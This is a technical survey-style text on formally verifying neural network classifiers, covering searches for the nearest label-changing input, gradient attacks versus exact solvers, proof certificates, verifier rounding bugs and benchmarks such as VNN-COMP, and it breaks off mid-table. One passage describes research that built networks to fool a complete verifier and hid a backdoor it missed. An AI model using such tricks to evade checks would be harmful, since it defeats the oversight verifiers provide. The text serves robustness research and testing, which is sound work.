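FGSM, the simplest attack, fails on this example because the gradient at the root is zero. It adds ε · sign(0) = 0 to each coordinate and returns the root, whatever ε is.

PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball instead. If it starts at (0.52, 0.51), both ReLUs are active, so B's score is 2x₁ − 1 and its gradient is (2, 0). Each step raises x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged, so in a ball of radius 0.22 the attack ends at (0.72, 0.51), the input at distance 0.22 from which the binary search started. PGD is designed to increase the loss without minimizing the distance to the root, so it went well past the nearest label change.

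PGD fails from any starting point in the left quarter of the ball, where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂, because both ReLUs are inactive there, so the score is flat and the attack never moves. Starting points in the other three quarters lead to a label change if the radius is at least 0.15, so PGD with one random start succeeds about three times in four. Tjeng and colleagues describe PGD's success rate in the same way, as the fraction of the ball from which gradient steps lead to some label-changing input. A verifier's answer does not depend on a starting point, so it avoids this failure.

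### When some queries go unanswered

Queries near ε* may exceed the time limit, and an unanswered query does not show whether its radius is above or below ε*. Bosman, Berger and colleagues studied this problem in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, using 12 MNIST networks from the verification literature. For each correctly classified image, they searched a fixed grid of 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, and recorded the largest radius proved safe below the first one with a counterexample. For the root in the example, that radius would be 0.149, with a counterexample at 0.151. If the query at either radius goes unanswered, the recorded value is still a valid lower limit, but the gap above it is wider.

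With a limit of one hour per query, failures widened the gap 61 times in 2,301 searches. Binary search over 200 values needs at most eight queries if every query returns an answer, but the searches on training images took 12.68 queries on average, and one took 74. Bosman and colleagues therefore also ran several queries at the same time. If the verifier proves the larger of two radii safe, it no longer needs to check the smaller one, and if it finds a counterexample at the smaller radius, it no longer needs to check the larger one. Running two queries at once reduced the average time per search from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds, although total processor time rose from 10,162 to 12,750 seconds. The recorded radii were the same at every level of parallelism.

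Bosman and colleagues also found that the same image often has a similar ε* on different networks. However, some images that one network misclassified after a tiny change needed a much larger change on another. The counterexamples also differed between networks, often in the class they were given. This suggests that, in training, a nearest input computed for one version of a network cannot simply be reused for a later one.

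### Minimising the distance directly

A mixed-integer solver can minimise the distance in a single run. Tjeng and colleagues add one variable d to the encoding of the network, with two inequalities for each input coordinate:

minimise d

subject to d ≥ x′ᵢ − xᵢ and d ≥ xᵢ − x′ᵢ for every coordinate i,

together with the constraints that describe the network, the valid inputs and the change of label. The inequalities force d to be at least as large as the largest change to any coordinate. Minimisation then pushes d down until it equals that change, which is the L-infinity distance. The new variable is continuous, so the number of binary variables stays the same.

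The solver still needs a range for the weighted sum entering each ReLU, and these ranges must hold wherever the solver may search. Without a limit on the radius, they have to cover all valid inputs, which makes them loose. A gradient attack helps here too, because the nearest input cannot be further away than the one the attack has found. In the example, the attack's distance of 0.22 limits both weighted sums to between −0.44 and 0.44. The upper line of the triangle relaxation is then h ≤ z/2 + 0.22 for each ReLU. With these ranges held fixed, the search goes like this:

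1. Without any branching, the relaxation allows h₁ = h₂ = 0.22 at the root itself. B appears to score 0.44 there, so the relaxed minimum distance is 0.
2. The solver branches on h₁. The relaxed minimum is 0.04 if h₁ is active, at (0.54, 0.54), and 0.08 if it is inactive, at (0.58, 0.42). This proves that ε* is at least 0.04.
3. It branches on h₂ in the first of these cases. Both new cases have an exact minimum of 0.15, and the solver now has a real label-changing input at that distance. The only open case has a relaxed minimum of 0.08, so ε* lies between 0.08 and 0.15.
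4. It branches on h₂ in the remaining case. If h₂ is active, the minimum is 0.15, and if h₂ is inactive, B scores 0 and no label change is possible. The lower limit reaches 0.15, which proves that no nearer input exists.

The solver narrows an interval around ε*, as binary search does. If it runs out of time, it can still report the nearest label-changing input found so far and a proven lower limit on ε*.

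This method needs a solver that can minimise a distance, but the fastest tools today usually check a fixed radius. Bosman and colleagues therefore chose binary search, which works with any verifier. They also describe MarabouOpt, a version of Marabou that minimises the distance directly and solves more cases than MIPVerify on some benchmarks.

With several rival classes, the nearest label-changing input is the closest of the nearest inputs from each class. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, split the Euclidean version of the problem into one minimisation per rival class. Once one search has found an input classified as a rival class at distance 0.05, a single proof that no input within that distance is classified as another rival class eliminates that other class.

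### The nearest input is a tie, and there may be many

The nearest label-changing input to a correctly classified root is one where two classes have equal scores. Brau and colleagues prove this for the Euclidean distance, and the same argument works for the L-infinity distance. Suppose the margin is positive at the root and negative at the nearest label-changing input. Scores change continuously along the straight line between the two, so the margin is 0 at some point in between. That point is closer to the root, so the other input was not the nearest.

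For this reason it matters whether a tie counts as a label change. If B had to score strictly more than A, the example would have no nearest input, because (0.6501, 0.5) would qualify but (0.65001, 0.5) would be nearer, and so on. Solvers avoid this by accepting ties or by requiring a small fixed difference between the scores. An exact tie is awkward as training data because rounding errors or the order of the classes can decide which class the network reports. The program that collects the inputs therefore has to run the network on each one, and may have to move it slightly further from the root to actually change the prediction.

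There is also often more than one nearest input. In the example, they fill the whole right-hand edge of the ball of radius 0.15, because B's score there does not depend on x₂. The solver's search determines which one it returns, so two solvers could return inputs 0.3 apart, which is twice ε*.

The cause is the L-infinity distance, which counts only the largest change. Suppose that the margin near the root is a linear function with weights wᵢ, and that no coordinate reaches the limit of its valid range. Moving every coordinate by d in the most harmful direction lowers the margin by d · Σ|wᵢ|, so

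ε* = (margin at the root) / Σ|wᵢ|.

Every coordinate with a nonzero weight must move by the full ε*, while a coordinate with zero weight can take any value within ε* of the root. In the example, the margin 1.3 − 2x₁ has weights −2 and 0, so ε* = 0.3/2 = 0.15 and x₂ is free. If no weight is zero, the nearest input is unique, and if it is an image, every pixel differs from the root by exactly ε*. Under the Euclidean distance, the nearest input in the example is unique, at (0.65, 0.5). To give a repeatable answer, a search could pick this input, for example by minimising the total size of the changes among the inputs at distance ε*.

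The solver treats pixel values as continuous, so the nearest input usually falls between the 256 brightness levels of an 8-bit image. Brau and colleagues note that the smallest distance found this way is a lower limit on the smallest distance when pixels must take whole brightness levels. Rounding the pixels can move the input back across the decision boundary, so the rounded image needs another check.

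### Lower limits without an input

Incomplete methods run faster because they skip the search over ReLU states, but they produce only the lower of the two limits on ε*. In the example, that limit is 0.075 with interval arithmetic and 0.1 with propagated linear bounds, and neither method produces a label-changing input. At a radius of 0.1, the linear bound reaches 0 at points such as (0.6, 0.5), where the real network gives B a score of only 0.2.

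Tjeng and colleagues compared such lower limits with exact minimum distortions on small MNIST networks, averaged over 100 test images. The networks had two or three hidden layers of 20 units and were not trained for this kind of verification. Under the L-infinity distance, the best lower limit was less than half the true minimum, and the gap grew with network depth.

In their paper on IADA, Liu and Liu write that methods based on dual optimisation and on reachable sets can compute "an upper bound" of the nearest-input problem. For the distance itself, these methods give a lower bound. A relaxation keeps all the true solutions and adds false ones, and the minimum over a larger set can only be lower or the same. Methods based on reachable sets compute a larger set that contains all the outputs a ball can produce, so a binary search for the largest radius at which this set stays within the root's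 class ends at or below ε*. Liu and Liu may have been thinking of the network's outputs, because the same methods do give an upper bound on the highest score that a rival class can reach in the ball.

The direction of the limit matters in practice because a true upper limit on ε* usually comes with a label-changing input, which IADA needs to add to the training set. Its pseudocode skips a root when the search returns no input. With an incomplete method alone, the algorithm could still rank roots by their lower limits, but it would have no label-changing inputs to add.

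A gradient attack gives an upper bound on ε*, because ε* is at most the distance to any label-changing input the attack finds. In the example, the attack and linear bounds together show that ε* lies between 0.1 and 0.22 without any branching, which settles every query outside that interval. However, starting the binary search from 0.1 instead of 0 saves only one of the eight queries.

### Carlini and colleagues' proofs on MNIST

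In 2017, Carlini and colleagues used binary search to measure how close a good attack comes to the true minimum distance. They trained an MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units and about 20,000 weights, which reached 97% accuracy. They also used adversarial training to train a second version on inputs generated by PGD. For each of 10 test images and each of the 9 other digits, they searched for the nearest input that the network would classify as that digit, for a total of 90 searches per network. ε* is the smallest of an image's nine distances, so the distance to a chosen digit can exceed it.

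Each search started from the result of a Carlini-Wagner attack and used Reluplex to narrow the interval to 0.001. When Reluplex ran out of time, they kept the best input found up to that point. The results for the L-infinity distance were:

| Network | Searches | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, after verification | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38 finished | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
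| Plain | all 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 81 finished | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | all 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 10.6% |

On the finished searches, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average, but in many cases the nearest input was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's result. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent settling in a local minimum. When they first took a small step from the root towards the nearest input, gradient descent went on to find it, but random first steps did not help much. The failures also clustered by image. On the adversarially trained network, the nearest inputs for one image of a 9 were between 21% and 47% closer than the attack's results. In the most extreme cases, the first gradient steps led away from the nearest input for most target digits.

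The finished searches on the plain network are not a random sample, because the attack's inputs were closer to the root in those searches. The figures in the table imply distances of about 0.042 in the 38 finished searches and 0.078 in the 52 unfinished ones. The 12% therefore describes the images and target digits with comparatively near decision boundaries. In the unfinished searches, verification improved on the attack by only about 2% on average, perhaps because the attack had done well or because Reluplex ran out of time before finding a nearer input.

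Reluplex finished far more searches on the adversarially trained network, even though the balls were larger. Carlini and colleagues suspected that this network made less use of its nonlinearity, but when they counted the ReLUs that changed state between each root and the input found, they saw no significant difference between the two networks. This count compares only two points in the ball, so it does not give the number of unstable ReLUs, which Tjeng and colleagues later linked to solving time.

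To measure the effect of adversarial training, Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 cases that Reluplex had finished on both networks. The mean distance to the nearest input of the target class rose from 0.039 to 0.165, an increase of 323%. They report an improvement of 423%, which is actually the ratio of the new distance to the old one. Since these distances are proven minima, up to the tolerance of 0.001, no stronger attack could reduce them. But the distance fell in 7 of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average, so training that moves the decision boundary away from most images can evidently move it closer to others. Computing a separate ε* for each root would identify those images, which an average over the training set would hide.

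Carlini and colleagues repeated the searches with the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. This adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. Reluplex finished only 6 of 90 searches on the plain network and 64 on the adversarially trained one.

### How close attacks come to the minimum

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. Marro and Lombardi trained nine small networks for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10, using three designs and three training methods. The networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. For about 2,250 test images from each collection, they ran six gradient-based attacks and random noise, and kept the nearest label-changing input that any of them found. They then used MIPVerify to compute the exact minimum distance. The experiment took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

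On average, the distance the attacks found exceeded the minimum by 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. The difference was smaller than 1/255, one brightness level, for about 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. Faster attack settings did about as well, at 4.65% and 2.04%, and took about eight hours in total on a single desktop computer.

These gaps are smaller than the 12% that Carlini and colleagues measured, probably for two reasons. Marro and Lombardi kept the best of seven results for each image, so one method could make up for another's failure. Their attacks could also change the label to any other class, whereas those of Carlini and colleagues had to reach a chosen digit.

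The errors were also predictable. A straight line fitted to the attack distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the true distances on average, so a simple correction would remove most of the error. If ε* serves only to rank the training examples, as in IADA's choice of where to search next, attacks may do almost as well as a verifier with a small fraction of the computation. Marro and Lombardi stress, however, that estimating the distance doesn't require finding the nearest input. Two label-changing inputs at almost the same distance from the root can be far apart, like the two ends of the edge in the two-input example. Attacks and a verifier could therefore give a network different inputs to train on even where their distances agree.

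These results also come from networks small enough for the solver to handle. The CIFAR-10 networks with standard training had only 48% to 56% accuracy, far below the state of the art. Marro and Lombardi also left out the images for which MIPVerify did not prove its answer optimal, on average 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images. If attacks do worse on those images, the true average gap is larger than reported.

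For bigger networks, exact minimum distances are mostly unavailable, and recent evaluations compare attacks with each other. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested distance-minimising attacks on networks for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their reference for each image is the smallest distance any attack in a large pool found. An attack scores 1 if it matches this reference at every radius, but its gap to the true minimum is still unknown. They recommend combining several attacks because no single one is best on every image and network. Under the L-infinity distance, their combinations matched or beat AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, on up to 10 of 13 networks trained to resist perturbations.

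*E-Globe* (2026) describes a verifier that searches for the lowest margin in a ball of fixed radius by solving a nonlinear optimisation problem, and compares it with PGD on 100 CIFAR-10 images at radii of 0.01 and 0.03. PGD took about 0.002 seconds per image, but the gap between its result and the optimum was often more than 0.2, compared with less than 0.005 for the verifier. These gaps are in the margin, so they cannot be converted directly into distances. They matter most near ε*, where the lowest margin in the ball is only just negative. An attack that narrowly misses this minimum finds no label change, and a binary search that treated this as proof would end with a lower limit above ε*.

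## What a finished search proves, and on which networks it finishes

For each query, a verifier returns a label-changing input, reports that the ball contains none, or runs out of time. These outcomes are not equally trustworthy, and only the first yields an input for the training set.

### A counterexample

Anyone who has the network can check a counterexample without trusting the verifier. They confirm that the input is valid and that no coordinate differs from the root's by more than ε, then run the network to see whether it predicts another class.

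The check is less clear-cut on the decision boundary, where the nearest label-changing input lies. On the two-input network of the earlier sections, one of the label-changing inputs nearest to the root (0.5, 0.5) is (0.65, 0.5), where both classes score exactly 0.3. But computers usually round to about 16 significant digits, so the predicted class can depend on the order of operations, even with the same weights and input. If a program computes z₁ as (x₁ + x₂) − 1, class B scores about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ below class A, and the network predicts A. If it computes x₁ + (x₂ − 1), B scores the same amount above A, and the network predicts B.

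The organisers of VNN-COMP changed their rules in 2026 because of such cases. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that met the constraints within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because one tool could prove the original property while another returned an input that satisfied only the loosened version, and both answers could count as correct. The input must now meet its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the outputs themselves with one fixed version of the software. If the outputs meet their condition only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the input to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. They acknowledge that their reference run also rounds, so borderline inputs can still change status. A training program has an easier task, because only the network it runs matters.

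### A proof that none exists

When a verifier proves that a ball contains no label-changing input, the user has no input to run through the network to check the result. The user has to trust that the verifier read the right network and ball, that all its bounds are valid, and that its search skipped no case. A proof certificate, which Marabou can produce, removes much of the need for this trust because it records the argument in a form that a separate, much simpler program can check.

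For piecewise-linear networks, the certificate rests on a fact about linear constraints known as Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, then some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction, such as 0.3 ≤ 0.24. Take the ball of radius 0.12 around (0.5, 0.5), for which branching on the ReLUs left three cases to close. In the case where h₁ is inactive, a label change would have to satisfy all of these:

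h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.3

h₁ = 0

h₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 0.12, where z₂ = x₁ − x₂

x₁ ≤ 0.62 and x₂ ≥ 0.38

Adding the first three constraints to half of each of the last two gives the contradiction 0.3 ≤ 0.24, so the weights 1, 1, 1, ½ and ½ are the certificate for this case. If both ReLUs are active, B's score is 2x₁ − 1, and doubling the upper limit on x₁ gives the same contradiction. If only h₁ is active, B's score is x₁ + x₂ − 1, and adding the upper limits on x₁ and x₂ gives the same contradiction.

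The full certificate is the tree of splits and one list of weights per closed case. The checker confirms that the cases cover every combination, that the ranges behind each relaxation are correct, and that each weighted sum is contradictory. This takes only additions and multiplications, so the checker can use exact fractions and avoid rounding. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the weights or whether its linear-program solver had a bug, but the checker still has to read the network and the ball correctly.

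Certificates can be very long, because every closed case needs its own list of weights. On the small CIFAR-10 network where β-CROWN explored about 510,000 branches per query, a certificate would contain hundreds of thousands of these lists. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring tools to supply proofs with their "none exists" answers as a longer-term goal.

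### A timeout

After a timeout, the user knows only that ε* lies between the largest radius that other queries around the same root have proved safe and the distance to the nearest label-changing input they have found. If the query that timed out was the only one, there are no such bounds, and the root adds nothing to the training set.

Queries take longest when the radius is close to ε*, so the roots missing after a search at one fixed radius are mostly those whose decision boundary lies near the edge of the ball, not a random sample. If the radius is 0.1, the search will usually find a label-changing input for a root with ε* = 0.02 and prove that the ball contains none for a root with ε* = 0.3. It is most likely to time out on roots with an ε* of 0.09 or 0.11.

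### What a correct proof does not cover

Even a correct proof covers one network and one ball. Several things lie outside it:

- **Other inputs.** A proof for radius 0.14 around (0.5, 0.5) covers every input whose coordinates both lie between 0.36 and 0.64. The input (0.62, 0.5) is among them, but if it is itself a root, its ε* is only 0.03, because the label changes at x₁ = 0.65.
- **Larger radii.** The same proof doesn't rule out a label change at 0.15, where one does occur.
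- **Other kinds of change.** Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, which is an L-infinity distance of 1, though a person sees the same digit. Rotations, changes of contrast, and arbitrary changes to a few pixels or a small patch also define different regions. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, needed 729 queries to cover every position of a 2 × 2 patch on one MNIST image.
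- **Whether the prediction is right.** The proof shows that the prediction stays the same across the ball. If the network misclassifies the root and the query compares predictions, a successful proof means that the network is wrong everywhere in the ball.
- **The network after its next weight update.** The proof depends on the exact weights, and training changes them at every step.

The last limit matters most when the search is part of training. Suppose the verifier has proved the ball of radius 0.14 safe on the two-input network, where class B scores at most 0.28 within the ball and class A scores 0.3. If a training step then raises the weights on h₁ and h₂ from 1 to 1.1, B can score 0.308, so the ball now contains a label change. The minimum distortion has fallen from 0.15 to about 0.136, which can't be learned from the old proof because it covers only the old weights.

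A proof with a larger margin still holds after larger weight updates. At radius 0.14, the two weights can grow by about 7% before the proof fails. At radius 0.1495, B already reaches 0.299, so an increase of 0.34% breaks the proof. The proofs that bound ε* most tightly are therefore the first to fail, and a search for the nearest input ends with such a proof.

Counterexamples are easier to reuse after an update, because one run of the network shows whether an old one still changes the label. If it does, its distance is still an upper limit on the new ε*, though a nearer counterexample may now exist. If it doesn't, the training may have had its intended effect.

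### How verifiers produce wrong answers

Most proofs that a verifier is sound assume exact arithmetic, but verifiers and networks both use rounded numbers. Suppose the weighted sum entering a ReLU can rise slightly above 0 in the ball, but the verifier's rounded upper bound is 0. The verifier then treats the ReLU as always inactive and ignores every input that activates it. This is usually harmless because the ignored value is tiny, but a later layer with very large weights can magnify it.

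Rounding also depends on the order of operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, evaluated from left to right, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) used rounding errors to construct networks whose true robustness differed radically from what a complete verifier computed. Zombori and colleagues also hid a backdoor in a network, a trigger that changes its behaviour, and the verifier missed it. Adding a very small perturbation to the weights defeated their particular attack. Someone searching around training examples on their own network doesn't face a network built to fool the verifier, but Jia and Rinard also found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's claims about normally trained networks.

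A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding its ranges outward, so that they contain the exact values. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness on ordinary processors. Even then, a bound on the exact network may not hold for the rounded outputs of the computer that runs the network, which is the main point of *No Soundness in the Real World*.

The general-purpose solvers inside some verifiers add their own tolerances. A mixed-integer solver typically accepts constraint violations of up to about 10⁻⁶. On the two-input network at a radius of 0.14985, the smallest margin is 0.0003, well above that tolerance. But dividing every score by 1,000 would reduce the smallest margin to 3 × 10⁻⁷ without changing the predictions. The solver could then accept a point that doesn't change the label.

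Solvers can also wrongly report that no counterexample exists. For VNN-COMP's vision transformers, a type of image network with more complicated operations than ReLU, Marabou computed bounds and passed the rest of the problem to the commercial solver Gurobi. Brix and colleagues record that Gurobi could answer "infeasible" where counterexamples were expected, which Marabou would report as a proof. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou had claimed to verify 100% of this benchmark in the 2023 competition. The results did not reveal the error because no participant could find a counterexample to any of the benchmark's problems, so a program that always answered "none exists" would also have scored 100%.

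### Tests with known answers

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to expose false proofs. They generated random inputs with random labels and, for half of them, planted a counterexample at a random point in the ball. They then trained networks to misclassify each planted counterexample by only a small margin and to classify everything else in the ball correctly, including any point a gradient attack could find. These goals conflict because a strongly misclassified point also affects the network's output nearby, which makes the point easy for an attack to find. Capping the margin kept the counterexamples hidden.

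The first version of the benchmark had 26 networks and 206 planted counterexamples. The networks included fully connected, convolutional and transformer designs, with three kinds of activation function. A verifier must be wrong if it reports a proof for a ball that contains a planted counterexample. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, and some of its creators also develop α,β-CROWN. VNN-COMP 2026 included a version with two networks and 60 problems.

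In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built balls that provably contain no label change. One of their constructions computes ε* with a mixed-integer solver and uses a slightly smaller radius. At 0.999 times ε*, several verifiers returned false counterexamples, which Troxell and colleagues attribute mainly to numerical tolerances. Across 31 problems of this kind, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and PyRAT each gave the correct answer on 19, nnenum on 24 and NeuralSAT on 27, and the rest were timeouts or errors. The correct answer in this construction depends on a solver that also has tolerances, so it is less certain than in their other constructions, which rely on algebra.

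When they instead set the radius slightly above ε*, so that a label change did exist, they found a more serious fault in one popular verifier, which mishandled output conditions joined by "or" and reported false proofs. A label-change query has this form whenever there are several rival classes, since the label may change to class 1, or class 2, and so on. The developers have since fixed the bug.

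VNN-COMP gives a rough idea of how often errors occur in practice. In the 2026 main track of 3,373 problems, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result each for α,β-CROWN and CORA, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for a new tool called Agate. The counts include missing counterexamples, and Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it had found, so most of these errors may not be false proofs. The counts may also be too low, because the organisers can recognise a false proof only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample to the same problem.

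A user can run similar checks. After a verifier reports that a ball contains no label-changing input, a gradient attack on the same ball takes little compute, and any such input it finds refutes the proof. ACT, another tool in the 2026 competition, runs sampled inputs through the network and checks that each unit's value falls within the range the verifier computed. This can expose an error in the bounds even if the sample contains no counterexample.

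### Why no verifier finishes on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here is a counterexample. Every other NP-complete problem can be translated into this one, so a method that always solved it quickly would solve all of them quickly. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

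3-SAT, a standard problem in the class, can be translated into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT problem asks whether true/false values for a set of variables can satisfy a list of conditions, such as "a, or not b, or c". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The example condition fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. A single ReLU computing max(0, b − a − c) outputs 1 for those values and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s.

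The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so each variable x needs a term that excludes them. The expression max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) works because it is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The network's margin is the sum of the terms for all conditions and variables, with one ReLU per condition and two per variable. The margin is never negative, and it is 0 only where every input is 0 or 1 and every condition holds. With ties counted as label changes, the ball of radius 0.5 around the root (0.5, 0.5, ..., 0.5) contains a label-changing input exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

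VNN-COMP includes networks of this type as a test with known answers. Its SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random problems with 2 to 100 variables, and the networks have as many ReLUs as the construction above.

The theorem also explains why the two definite outcomes need such different amounts of evidence. A counterexample is always short and checkable, but no comparably short proof is known for every case where none exists, so a certificate may have to grow exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs.

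The theorem concerns the worst case, so it can't be used to predict how hard a trained network will be to verify. Results from Troxell and colleagues suggest that size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. In one of their constructions, the first layers map the whole ball to a single point, so the prediction cannot change within the ball, however wide or deep the rest of the network is. They enlarged the later layers to make verification harder, but four of the five verifiers they tested solved all five problems of this type, in less than six seconds on average. The fifth couldn't process the networks.

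Another construction is difficult because it contains pairs of ReLUs that receive the same sum s with different constants, such as max(0, s + 0.1) − max(0, s). The true difference is never negative, but the triangle relaxation treats the two ReLUs separately. If s ranges from −1 to 1, then at s = −0.1 the relaxation allows the first ReLU to be 0 and the second to be 0.45, a difference of −0.45. With many such pairs, the verifier has to split on them to recover the lost precision. Within ten minutes per problem, each of the five verifiers solved between 31 and 36 of 46 such problems. These tests ran on CPUs, which puts tools designed for GPUs, such as α,β-CROWN, at a disadvantage.

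### What the 2026 competition solved

The largest current comparison is VNN-COMP 2026, where the best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the main track. Its success rate varied widely between benchmarks, and the table shows its results on four of them. Where Ladner and colleagues state no time limit per problem, the table gives their total for the benchmark divided by the number of problems.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Weights | Limit per problem | Solved |
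|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Classifiers with certified training | 3,072 or more | not given | 360 s on average | 38 of 60 |

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the collision-avoidance networks in 2017. Some of those problems originally took days or never finished, but three tools now solve all of them in under two minutes each. The largest network in the competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million weights, but its 18 problems allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, so its size alone is little evidence of what verifiers can do when every input value can change.

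These shares don't apply directly to a training set, because people who propose benchmarks often choose difficult problems. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark, left out the images that simple linear bounds can verify. For the certified-training benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. He then chose ten images for each network, three of which had timed out.

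The full run is a better guide, and it left 2,994 of 60,000 queries unsettled, about 5%. On a CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 2/255, 6.6% timed out, and on a wider version of the same network, 14.3% did. At 8/255 only 1.3% timed out on both, but those networks misclassified over 42% of the images before any change, and such images need no search. All six networks had certified training, which optimises provable bounds and so makes later verification easier. A network with ordinary training would probably leave more queries unsettled.

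SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples only with PGD, a simple attack, found 1,007 in the main track, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. It completed far fewer proofs, 544 compared with 1,982. On the last three benchmarks in the table, PGD alone found 170 counterexamples, and no tool found more than 171. However, α,β-CROWN left 90 problems unsolved on these benchmarks, and some of them may contain label-changing inputs that are hard to find. At a fixed radius, then, a verifier mainly adds proofs. It adds more new inputs when the aim is to find the nearest one, because an attack's input may be much further away than the nearest.

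### Sharing work between balls and between networks

Searches over a training set repeat a lot of work because many roots are similar, queries around one root differ only in radius, and successive versions of a network differ by small weight updates. Researchers have tried to exploit each of these similarities.

A single proof can cover several roots if it covers a region that contains all their balls. On the two-input network, the balls of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5) and (0.52, 0.5) fit into the box where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.62 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Class B scores at most 0.24 in that box, so one query proves that neither ball contains a label change. If the roots are far apart, the box may contain a label change that lies in neither ball, and the joint proof fails. BaVerLy, a verifier from 2025, therefore groups balls on which the network computes in similar ways, verifies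 each group together and refines the group when a joint proof fails. This saves work on balls that contain no label change, but the balls useful for training do contain one, and they still have to be handled individually.

If a verifier has shown that a particular combination of ReLU states allows no label change in a ball around a training example, the same is true in every smaller ball around that example. When a query in a binary search over the radius finds a counterexample, the verifier may already have ruled out many such combinations, and the next query, at a smaller radius, can skip them. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* reuses results in this way. The skipped combinations need no new proof, but only if the network's weights stay the same.

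**Successive versions of a network.** After a weight update, the proofs of the closed cases no longer hold, but the old tree of splits may still work. On the two-input network with ε = 0.12, the tree had five nodes, three of them closed cases. After the update that raises both output weights to 1.1, class B can score at most 0.264 in each of the three cases, so the same splits are still enough to prove the ball safe. The verifier computes bounds only for the three closed cases and skips the two nodes above them. A binary tree with n closed cases has n − 1 nodes above them, so skipping those saves less than half of the bounds. Larger savings require using what the first search revealed to choose better splits.

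Das and colleagues studied a method that reuses part of a proof between queries. The verifier first proves that every value in some box at layer k leads to the right class, and stores this box as a template. For a later query, it computes the range of each unit up to layer k. If the ranges at layer k all fit inside the template, the verifier has proved the query and can skip the remaining layers.

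They give a formula for the speedup over r queries with m templates on a network of L layers:

speedup = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L)

Here ν is the time to process one layer, and ρ is the fraction of queries that fit into a template. Making a template takes λ times as long as one normal query, and η is the time to compare a query with a template. The method saves time only when the last term, the saved work, exceeds the two terms before it, the added work. In a seven-layer network with a template after layer 2, the speedup could approach 7/2 = 3.5 if every query fit and the added work took negligible time.

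Das and colleagues found that ρ varies widely. A template can contain a query only if every unit that is unstable in the query is also unstable in the template. When the queries have different unstable units, a template that contains them all has so many unstable units that the verifier cannot prove anything from it.

They tested an existing fixed policy for using templates and their own method, FastCert, which samples 200 queries per image to decide whether and where templates will help. They ran 750,000 queries on each network. With one of their two methods for generating queries, verification ran at 0.86 to 1.91 times its template-free speed under the fixed policy, and at 0.98 to 2.10 times under FastCert. On CIFAR-10 networks with standard training, no query fitted a template, so the fixed policy only slowed verification. The speedups were largest on networks with certified training.

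These experiments differ from a search around every training example in ways that mostly reduce the expected benefit. All the queries for an image concerned changes to some of its pixels, sometimes 100 or more at once, so one template could serve up to 75,000 queries. With a single ball per root, r is 1 unless several roots share a template. Making one template already takes longer than an ordinary query, because the verifier has to find the largest provable ball and then widen its ranges step by step. When r is 1, the template can save at most the time of one query, so the method would be slower overall. Templates also depend on the weights of the later layers, so each needs a new proof after every weight update. The verifiers in the study were also incomplete and returned no label-changing inputs.

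### The cost of one search per example

The estimates below are for 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. They assume that a single machine runs the searches one after another, one per example, that the weights stay fixed throughout, and that searches on the training images take as long on average as those in published experiments. Those experiments used different machines, so the rows show only orders of magnitude and can't be used to rank the tools.

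| Search | Network | Time per example | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radius, MIPVerify | MNIST, 4,804 ReLUs, trained to optimise provable bounds | 3.52 s | 2 days |
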